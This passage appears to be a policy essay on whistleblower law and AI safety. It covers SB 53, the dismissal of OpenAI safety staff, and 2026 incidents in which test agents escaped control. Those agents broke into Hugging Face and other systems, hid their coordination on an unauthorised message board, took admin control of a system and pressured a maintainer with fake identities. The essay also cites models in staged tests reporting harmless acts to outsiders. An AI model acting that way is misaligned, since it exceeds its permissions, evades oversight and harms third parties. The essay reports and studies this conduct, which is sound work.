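But people can often raise a concern without making a technical judgement. The Midas Project only had to notice that OpenAI had promised an assessment and hadn't published it. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that under SB 53 it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company that wrote its own rules is in a weak position to say that outsiders aren't qualified to check whether it followed them.

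The objection is stronger when people claim more than they can know. The website owner can accurately report the times of the requests and the address they came from. If he announces that a particular company's AI attacked him, he may be accusing the wrong company. Given what he knows, his duty is to pass the records to someone with the expertise to work out what they mean.

### Whether the people at risk should have to speak

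It can also seem unfair to give the public a duty to expose dangers that others created. When California sued OpenAI, the state Attorney General's Office said the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from the company's "unsafe experiments". A company that profits from a risky test should pay to monitor it rather than rely on strangers to notice when something goes wrong.

But people outside a company sometimes notice a problem first. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days after it happened. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. If any of those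 people had noticed and reported the misuse, OpenAI might have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

Young gives victims a share of responsibility for similar reasons. Sweatshop workers have the strongest interest in better conditions, and they know things about the factories that outsiders don't. She cites research finding that employers' monitoring schemes often fail, or even harm workers, when they don't involve workers meaningfully. But where workers can't organise freely, she says, they can fulfil their responsibility only if others publicise their complaints, put pressure on those obstructing them and give them material help.

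Young also separates this responsibility from blame. People usually blame victims to excuse someone else, but she excuses nobody. If the website owner never reports the strange requests, the developer is no less at fault for letting its model into his system.

So the objection seems right about who should pay, but it doesn't show that victims have no duty. Someone whose house catches fire because of a neighbour's carelessness should still warn the people next door. The website owner should send his records to someone who can use them, because the model may be attacking other sites too. He shouldn't have to hire an investigator, and the developer should reimburse him for any costs of dealing with the incident.

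## Where a job duty ends and a citizen's responsibility begins

The website owner in the invented case can send his records to the state without risking his job, because he doesn't work for the developer. The safety tester and the infrastructure engineer do, and the law may treat them very differently even if they report the same escape. Some whistleblower laws leave the tester unprotected because reporting danger is part of a tester's job, while California's SB 53 may leave the engineer unprotected because reporting danger isn't part of her job.

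### Losing protection for doing the job

Lawyers call a report that someone makes as part of their normal work "duty speech". The best-known American case about it is *Garcetti v. Ceballos*, decided by the Supreme Court in 2006. Richard Ceballos, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, thought that a sheriff's deputy had seriously misrepresented the facts to get a search warrant. He wrote a memo recommending that his office drop the case, and said that his superiors then punished him for it. By five votes to four, the Court held that the First Amendment didn't protect the memo. Public employees have some freedom to speak as citizens, but Ceballos had written the memo as part of his job, and the majority thought an employer could control work it had commissioned.

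Justice John Paul Stevens objected that this gave employees a reason to go public before talking frankly to their bosses. If Ceballos had sent the same criticisms to a newspaper, he might have had a better claim.

The First Amendment restricts only the government, so the ruling doesn't apply to a company such as OpenAI. But private employers have won with a similar argument under other laws. In a 1996 case, a company fired its personnel director after she told it that it might be breaking the law on overtime pay. A federal appeals court held that the wage law didn't protect her from retaliation, because she had only been doing her job.

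Congress has partly fixed the problem for federal employees, who have their own whistleblower law. Courts had excluded speech made as part of the job from that law too. In 2012 Congress restored protection for it, but required employees to meet the extra burden of proving that the employer had acted in reprisal. In 2017 it limited that burden to employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing. These employees are the closest government equivalent to AI safety testers, so the federal model offers testers little reassurance.

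Safety researchers, evaluators and red-teamers (who attack models to find their flaws) routinely report problems at AI companies. In their July 2026 guide, *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch warn that employers may argue that these people were "merely doing their job" and so have no protection. Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. The pair recommend that laws protect duty speech explicitly and "without heightened scrutiny", which would rule out an extra burden like the federal one.

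An employer could object that it has to be able to judge its testers' work. If the law protects every report of danger, a tester who writes careless reports could claim retaliation whenever the company tries to dismiss them. The guide's rules on evidence partly address this objection. The employee would have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the company could still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

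Ganz and Koch want the law to presume that any dismissal or discipline within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation. A red-teamer who reports a dangerous flaw every month would always be within 90 days of a protected report, so her employer would have to rebut that presumption whenever it disciplined or dismissed her. A legislature could avoid this by protecting reports made as part of the job but starting the 90 days only when someone takes a concern beyond their usual reporting line.

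### After the tester has filed the report

Job descriptions also matter morally, mainly because they determine who has to look for danger. Nobody could blame the infrastructure engineer for not checking how the model behaves, but once she has seen the log entries, she should report them, as the Kew Gardens principles imply.

The tester's job duty can also end. If the tester writes up the model's odd answer and asks for the test to stop, and the manager replies that the schedule comes first, the tester has done what the job requires. A tester who then went over the manager's head, or to the Attorney General, would be acting as a citizen who happens to know about a danger. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face were in roughly this position once they received a reply.

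Someone who accepts the engineering codes would say the job duty ends later, since the NSPE's code requires an engineer whose judgement is overruled to notify any other appropriate authority. But on either account, a person can start with a job duty and end with a civic responsibility without learning anything new about the danger.

Excluding duty speech from legal protection looks especially unwise because it leaves a tester's first report unprotected, when the company could still fix the problem quietly, but may protect a later report to someone outside. A company that wants to hear about problems early should want the law to protect the first report at least as well as the later one.

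### Who may report what in California

California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, including SB 53, to a government agency or to someone at the company with the authority to deal with it. It applies whether or not making the report was part of the employee's job, so the tester would not lose protection for the reason Ceballos did.

Only covered employees have SB 53's protection when they report a danger that breaks no law. A court could hardly exclude reports they make as part of their jobs, since dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents is the work that makes them covered. The people who risk losing protection are those with other jobs.

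Nobody yet knows exactly who SB 53 protects. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis of the Act, explains that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, since some thefts of model weights count as critical safety incidents. A narrow reading could include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. The infrastructure engineer might qualify under the broad reading if guarding the network is part of keeping the training computers running. She wouldn't qualify under the narrow one, and she might have to sue the company after being fired to find out which reading is correct.

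The restriction has some basis, because people who work on these risks are best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. The Attorney General should therefore take a safety tester's report seriously, but this is a weak reason to let a company punish anyone else who sends one, especially when that person has the best evidence of anyone at the company, as the engineer does in the invented case.

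The engineer may be able to protect herself by reporting that the company broke its published safety framework. Suppose the framework says the company tests dangerous models only on machines with no outside connection. If the company is large enough for SB 53 to hold it to that framework, her log entries give her reason to think it has broken the law, and any employee may report that. Employees may also report that the company has made misleading statements about catastrophic risk, left required information out of a transparency report, or failed to tell the state about a critical safety incident.

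But if the framework doesn't mention network connections, the same log entries may not help her. She couldn't easily argue that the company failed to report a critical safety incident, because she has no evidence that the model hurt anyone or deceived its developer. Her protection could therefore depend on how the company worded its promises and whether she has read them.

The tester faces a different difficulty because the evidence is weak. To report a danger that breaks no law, even a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The model's escape from its developer's control is the right kind of event, but the tester must also have reason to fear that a single incident could exceed SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. One answer containing a suspiciously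 recent fact is far from enough to support that fear, and the engineer's logs would add only evidence that the model may have got into a small website.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that these limits have odd results. A risk of 49 deaths apparently wouldn't be enough. A model that threatened hundreds of people in separate incidents might not qualify either, nor would a huge cyberattack that a person told the model to carry out. The larger problem it raises is that employees who are unsure whether a danger is big enough may say nothing, because nobody can calculate the harm from a new kind of AI risk with much confidence.

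California's rules don't cover contractors, although frontier companies often hire them for red-teaming and safety evaluations. Someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat him as an employee. The contractor in the invented case has moved on to another client, so he would have a harder time making that argument. SB 53 also doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation, even if they are helping with a government investigation.

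### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's general whistleblower law protects people who report an employer's practices that they reasonably believe are illegal or pose a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". A risk of significant harm to one person can be enough. The law also covers former employees and individual contractors, and it applies whether or not reporting was part of the person's job. The engineer, the tester and the contractor could all report the escape without first working out whether it broke a law.

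Researchers would have to work under New York law to have its protection, and OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. A researcher in a company's New York office may therefore be freer to report a danger than a colleague in California who discovered it.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive covers the widest range of people. Besides employees, it protects contractors, volunteers, shareholders, board members and people who work for a company's suppliers. They must have learned about the problem through their work, even if looking for such problems wasn't part of their job. The Directive also protects relatives who could face retaliation at their own jobs. This could make a difference in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI, as *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes.

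The AI Act extends the Directive's protections to people who report breaches of the Act. These protections began to apply in August 2026, but they don't cover reports of dangers that breach no rule. This gap may be small for a model already on the market, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring one may itself be a breach. But the model in the invented case is still being tested, and the Act mostly doesn't cover testing before release. An engineer in California might also struggle to use a European law against her American employer.

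American federal law protects private-sector workers who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, but most AI safety warnings don't fall into any of these categories. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body. According to the paper, it is unclear whether any current law would have protected that employee.

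Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would fill this gap by protecting employees who report a breach of the law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Its wording is almost the same as SB 53's, but it doesn't require the danger to result from a catastrophic risk. Federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues say courts haven't required a threat of catastrophe before an employee may speak.

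The word "specific" would still exclude some concerns. The engineer could point to a particular model, machine and connection. A researcher who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast might be describing a much greater danger, but would find it harder to identify the company and the act that posed it.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress passes a version of that bill every year, which gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The amendment also covers contractors. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. In late August all three were still proposals.

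The table shows how these laws apply to four people from the invented case, assuming that each reports to a public authority, has good grounds for the report and works where the law applies. A "breach" means a breach of a law that the statute covers, and a "danger" means a danger that breaks no law.

| Person | California, including SB 53 | New York's general law | EU Directive and AI Act | Proposed federal law, defence bill version |
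|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure engineer | Protected for a breach, probably not for a danger | Protected for either | Protected for a breach only | Protected for either |
| Safety tester | Protected for a breach, and for a danger if it is catastrophic | Protected for either | Protected for a breach only | Protected for either |
| Contractor | Not protected, unless a court treats him as an employee | Protected for either | Protected for a breach only | Protected for either |
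| Outside evaluator | Not protected against the developer | Doubtful, unless the developer hired him personally | Protected for a breach only | Unclear, unless he counts as a contractor |

Only California treats the engineer and the tester differently, so a legislature can evidently write a whistleblower law without considering whose job it was to find the danger. The evaluator has the least certain protection overall, which is a serious weakness for anyone who wants evaluators to give the warnings. Ganz and Koch recommend covering both evaluation organisations and the people who work for them.

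### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and three of its safety staff disagreed about what the staff's jobs had allowed them to do. Forlini (2026) writes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had been dismissed.

Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI while it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on that investigation and was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of misbehaviour, but some new designs could make this much harder. Wang, a programme manager, had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe.

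Much of this work involved talking to outsiders. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate, and METR needed someone at the company to answer its questions. Negotiating an agreement between companies also required Balesni to speak to people at the others.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said the company told him this only verbally and didn't specify which messages were at fault. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni's similar account appears in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

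Wang's case was different. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter Korbak and colleagues published on 8 October, she had permission to use the account for recruiting and asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but IT failed to remove it. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. The letter says she told the executive within minutes when she opened a sensitive one by accident.

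OpenAI replied publicly the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. One of its research leaders wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

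### "The mandates of our jobs"

Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed all three, that they worked on safety, or that Korbak's job included talking to METR. The two sides disagree about whether the three mishandled sensitive information and whether that was really why OpenAI fired them. Balesni called the stated reason a pretext and said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

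In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say they don't believe they ever went beyond "the mandates of our jobs" in dealing with outsiders. They write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its policies while the work went on. They say Korbak tried to follow those policies as they stood, and that Balesni discussed his work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

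OpenAI says its policies were clear, but the letter describes rules that were still changing. Both could be partly right if the company had a clear rule against sharing certain technical details but no clear rule about how freely a contact person could talk to an investigator. To settle this, OpenAI would need to say which rule each of the three broke, and it hasn't done so publicly. It may have legal or privacy reasons for saying little about former employees, but without those details outsiders have no good way to check its account.

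Later reporting added possible evidence. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones before firing them and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their encrypted Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, METR's partner in the Hugging Face investigation.

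This evidence fits either side's account, since someone leaking secrets would want the messages to disappear, but so might someone who cared about privacy. The setting also made it harder for the three to prove their innocence, because they may no longer have the messages that would show what they said. A company can reasonably require staff to keep records of their conversations with evaluators, but it should tell them so before the conversations start.

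The three also deny being the source of a September article in The Information about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that had raised security concerns. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such techniques. They had heard rumours that someone had shared a memo meant for the board, but say OpenAI never raised this with them.

The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. Wang's account shows why the three cases need separate judgements. She could have made an innocent mistake with an email account while one of her colleagues broke a rule about outside evaluators, or the other way round.

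### Whether whistleblower law would have helped

The researchers' main defence is that they were doing their jobs. That is a good answer to an accusation of misconduct, but it could defeat a whistleblower's claim under a law that doesn't protect speech made as part of a job. If Korbak had worked under such a law, he would have had to show that talking to METR was part of his job in order to defend his conduct, and that it was outside his job in order to gain protection.

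California law doesn't put Korbak in that position, but SB 53 protects disclosures only to certain authorities and company insiders. METR is a private nonprofit, and being chosen as OpenAI's investigator didn't make it a public body. Even if Korbak had told METR about a catastrophic danger, SB 53 would not clearly have protected that conversation.

The three would have a stronger claim if they could show that OpenAI fired them for concerns they had raised with managers or executives. Given their work, all three were probably covered employees. They would still have to show that the law protects the concerns they raised, as it would concerns about a breach of SB 53, and that raising them contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. A court could examine the company's investigation and the details missing from the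 two sides' statements.

A promise to let evaluators in isn't enough to protect the employees who work with them, because those employees depend on the company's permission and the company can later dispute what that permission covered. Written rules would help both sides, and Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, the staff who remain still need to know what they may tell METR.

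The letter also urged OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models and to keep its September promise to give independent evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations and remained committed to bringing in evaluators. The three said their dismissals had already made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang thought the message to everyone left at OpenAI was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". METR declined to comment on the firings.

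On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman about the three "apparent whistleblowers" OpenAI had fired. Constantin reports that they asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared and with whom, why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal, and whether the company had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply, and the researchers don't appear to have sued.

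## Who sees the danger first

The infrastructure engineer in the invented case ought to speak because she has seen the log entries, even though looking for them wasn't her job. If knowing about a danger creates a duty to speak, it matters who usually knows. In 2026 several companies' AI models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and the published accounts show who noticed most of these break-ins.

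### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face was the first to raise the alarm about an attack on its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a break-in by an autonomous AI system that the company had detected and stopped earlier that week. Its monitoring uses a language model to separate worrying signals from routine ones, and several signals together had revealed the attack. Hugging Face had told the police, but it didn't know whose model the attacker was using. It thought the model might be either a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or one that anyone could download.

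OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble. According to the technical report it published in August, one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in a cybersecurity test exchanging messages through a system for installing software. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of that system. OpenAI took it offline, made some repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

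OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about odd activity in OpenAI's research systems prompted a new investigation. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Both companies had been investigating the same incident, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

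In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity "internally". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI hadn't known what its models had done until Hugging Face's post. Both accounts can be true. OpenAI's own alert showed that its agents were misbehaving inside its systems, but it came three days after the post, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to confirm the connection.

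The outside inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examined how the agents had behaved, mostly between 7 and 13 July. It didn't examine who at OpenAI knew what, so it can't settle that question. The researchers worked for METR and Redwood Research under an agreement with OpenAI that excluded the company's safeguards and internal investigation and let OpenAI redact anything that wasn't public. They said they had disclosed any redactions that were important to their conclusions.

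The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned for two days, but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They began with roughly 80 transcripts and ended with about 1,300. They found that around 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They warned that the model often made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying.

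So the public knows a good deal about the agents from outside investigators, but it depends on OpenAI to learn when the company's staff noticed something wrong. OpenAI published dates that embarrass it, and it conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### Incidents found by looking back

Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the connection had been left open in a test environment built by a partner company, Irregular. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July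 and told the public three days later.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic initially reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. In a related case, the security system of PyPI, the public library of Python software, caught a malicious package and automatically removed it about an hour after Claude uploaded it. Anthropic learned that Claude had uploaded the package only when it reviewed its test records in July.

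Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January. Assembling transcripts for METR's investigation led the company to find it in August, and it disclosed the incident on 9 September, according to Reuters. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Whoever finds an incident usually describes it first. In July Anthropic called its three cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had been reckless and had explained away strong evidence that the internet was real. It said it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed. Early disclosure was still useful because the victims needed to know, but it gave the public an account too favourable to the models.

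Monitoring worked faster at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given the models it was testing access to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* says that on 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had been trying to get malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to pressure one of its maintainers. They stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. The agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions AISI counted.

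The institute briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It published its findings on 4 August (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A maintainer of the software project had also spotted the malicious code and rejected it, but could not have known that the attack came from a British government test.

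It is less clear who noticed the incidents at Meta and Google. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that Meta blamed an error by its testing partner. The Information first reported the story in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and a Meta spokesperson promised Fortune (2026) a full account later. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. A news report quoted by the software developer Willison (2026) says Irregular ran that test too, and was involved in similar incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

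| Incident | Who noticed | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, within days; OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, without knowing the culprit; OpenAI on 21 July |
| Three Claude incidents, the earliest in April | Anthropic, reviewing old tests on 23–24 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Fourth Claude incident, January | Anthropic, in August, while preparing for METR's inquiry | Anthropic, 9 September |
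| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in British tests, 25–28 July | AISI's security team, 28 July | AISI, 4 August |
| Meta model hacks a company | Unclear | The Information and Meta, early August |
| Gemini hacks three companies, May | Unclear | Google, confirming it in September |

### What so few cases can show

Only four rows of the table have a clear first witness, and in only one of them was that witness the victim. If those four were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of incidents that victims notice first would run from under 1 per cent to about 81 per cent, which rules out very little.

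The incidents in the table aren't a random sample either. Anthropic looked for incidents because of OpenAI's disclosure, and the same testing partner appears in several rows. The table also leaves out incidents that nobody found or published. The news site The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, though most presumably did less damage.

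Though few, these cases show that a developer is not always the first to know what its models have done, and that victims do not always notice an attack. They also suggest that one company's disclosure can lead another to discover its own incidents, since Anthropic might have waited months to search its old tests if OpenAI had stayed silent. Companies therefore have a reason to disclose an incident even after they have fixed the fault and warned the victim.

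The table can make insiders look less important than they were, because it doesn't list any employee as the person who told the public. People at OpenAI had noticed the message board weeks before the attack, and two had reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring, but what they knew didn't lead anyone to stop the tests in time.

### Who finds corporate fraud

Researchers have much better data on corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, because lawyers sue so readily when a share price falls that few known frauds at big companies escape one. They left out small companies and cases that courts had dismissed or that settled for very little. Then they read the news coverage and legal documents to work out who had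 exposed each fraud.

Employees detected 17 per cent of the frauds, and the media and industry regulators 13 per cent each. Auditors detected 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, 7 per cent, although it was their job to watch companies' accounts. The three economists concluded that detecting fraud "takes a village".

Their figures show who exposed each fraud, but other people may have known about it. In healthcare, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Healthcare companies often bill the government, and American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. Healthcare employees probably aren't three times as likely to notice fraud, so the difference suggests that many employees in other industries know about a fraud and keep quiet.

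Employees seem to play a much bigger role in another set of figures. People often say that whistleblowers uncover 40 per cent of fraud and internal audits only 16.5 per cent. These figures come from the 2016 report of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators. In the 2,410 cases its members described, tips uncovered 39.1 per cent (rounded up to 40 in the popular claim) and internal audits uncovered 16.5 per cent.

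Calling every tip whistleblowing is a bigger mistake, because only about half of the tips came from employees. Many of the rest came from customers and suppliers. Employees' tips uncovered roughly 20 per cent of the frauds, plus whatever share of the anonymous tips came from staff. That is still more than internal audits found, but the gap is far smaller than the popular version suggests. The association's 2024 report, based on 1,921 cases, gives similar results. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of the frauds and internal audits 14 per cent, and employees again sent about half of the tips.

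The two studies also cover different crimes. The association's members mostly investigate people who steal from or cheat their own employer, so the employer wants to know. Dyck and colleagues studied companies that had deceived their investors, often with senior managers involved. An engineer who reports that her company is hiding an escaped model is more like an employee at one of those companies. If the company doesn't yet know that the model has escaped, she is more like someone reporting a thief in the accounts department, and her managers may welcome the report.

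Neither study can count frauds that nobody discovered. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, estimates that only about a third of frauds are normally detected. The estimate relies on the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced its clients to hire new auditors. These auditors had good reason to examine the old accounts closely, so the economists compared the frauds discovered at those companies with the frauds discovered elsewhere.

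### Where fraud is a poor guide to AI

A fraud has already happened and broken the law by the time someone finds it, so an investigator can look for false invoices and say what rule they broke. The incidents in the table are fairly similar to fraud, because the models had entered real systems without permission and left records. It is therefore reasonable to expect that different people will find different incidents, as they do with fraud, and that victims and outsiders will find some of them.

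Many AI dangers, such as a model's ability to help build a biological weapon or development that outpaces testing, have harmed nobody yet and may break no law. They leave no clear evidence comparable to a false invoice, and two competent people can disagree about whether the same test results are alarming. Customers are unlikely to report a problem with a model that hasn't been released. The employees and evaluators who see the tests probably matter more in detecting these dangers than in detecting fraud, although the fraud figures don't show how much more.

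Another difference is that managers who falsify the accounts know what they are doing and try to hide it, so other people have to find it. Anthropic apparently did not know that its models had attacked anyone, even though the evidence was in its own files. A company in that position can discover a great deal by reading its own records, but there are so many of them that companies now use AI to do most of the reading. Anthropic's search covered 481 million transcripts.

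### When the first witness is an AI

The agents themselves were the first to see the Hugging Face attack. Hundreds of them read about it on the message board as it happened, and many wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task or unethical. One agent refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which went on to do it.

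The recorded reasons are rather ordinary. One agent noticed exposed credentials but decided that reporting them wasn't its task. Another asked itself whether it could notify someone, answered "No user" because no person was taking part in the test, and didn't look for another way to report. One agent that found a private key did call for urgent containment, but it posted the message on a board read by the other agents. An AI did most of the searching, so Wijk and colleagues may have missed some cases, but they seem unlikely to have missed a successful warning to a human.

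In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to report dangerous behaviour by itself or other AIs to the people it works for, even if they haven't asked. Anthropic accepts that reporting people to outsiders could in principle be right if the misconduct is severe and Claude has exhausted its other options, which resembles De George's conditions for human whistleblowers. For now, though, it wants Claude to "basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing as an option". Its reasons are that Claude's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

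OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, is blunter. The September 2025 version says a model must not adopt goals of its own, such as "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", and gives whistleblowing as an example. This need not stop an agent from telling its own user about a problem. If an agent on the message board had warned OpenAI's staff, it would in effect have been reporting to its employer, not enforcing the law.

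In staged tests, models have sometimes gone much further than these rules allow. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes scenarios in which the model found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. When it had access to email and instructions to act boldly, it often contacted the authorities or journalists. In one case it wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration about a fictional company's plan to falsify the results of a drug trial.

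Agrawal, Xiao, Bergman and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, tested several companies' models on varied invented cases of misconduct. Some model families reported misconduct to outsiders far more often than others. Models reported much more often when the prompt encouraged them to act morally, and less often when the task was more complicated or when they had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow.

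Those results may help explain why the agents at OpenAI told nobody. They had long, difficult tasks, a narrow goal and no encouragement to think about ethics. Many had also taken part in the cheating, whereas the model in the invented cases usually has no part in the misconduct. But the models were different, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Another experiment gives reason to doubt the models' judgement. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one AI to test another in invented scenarios, and tried it on 14 models. Some attempted to report a company for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. They seemed to respond more to the familiar elements of a whistleblowing story than to actual harm.

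### Should an AI be able to report outside the company?

The best argument for having AI agents voice safety concerns is that they may be the only witnesses. If agents do most of a company's work, fewer people will see what it does and be able to expose it. An executive who wanted to hide an escaped model would once have needed the engineer, the tester and probably several others to keep quiet. With obedient agents in those jobs, the executive wouldn't have to persuade anyone, and an agent that can report only to the company would be reporting to the person responsible. An agent also has no salary or visa to lose, so it could speak when a frightened employee wouldn't.

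The main argument against having AI agents report wrongdoing is that they would often be wrong. Suppose that one task in 100,000 involves serious wrongdoing, and that a model reports every such case but also wrongly reports one innocent task in 1,000. It would accuse about 100 innocent people for each guilty one. A human whistleblower who makes this mistake makes it once, but thousands of copies of a model can make it on the same afternoon. Regulators would soon learn to ignore the reports, including the correct ones.

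A model also sees only what people show it. Researchers can persuade it that an imaginary company is faking a drug trial, so a dishonest company could persuade it that a real competitor is doing so. It can mistake real events for fictional ones too. Claude Mythos 5 kept concluding that the real internet was a simulation while it was attacking real systems. An agent prone to both errors might report a fictional crime to the police, then dismiss a real one as part of a test.

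A doctor or lawyer who thought an AI might report her because of a misunderstanding would stop giving it confidential documents. A model trained to act against its users whenever it judges them to be doing wrong may also be harder to control in general, which is undesirable when the worry is about its judgement.

At present these objections seem stronger than the case for outside reports, especially because models have shown poor judgement about what is real. The objections are much weaker against reports inside the company. If an agent had sent OpenAI's security team a false alarm about the message board, someone would have wasted a few minutes. If people come to trust such reports, a company could also copy the most serious ones to an outside evaluator, so that an executive couldn't just delete them.

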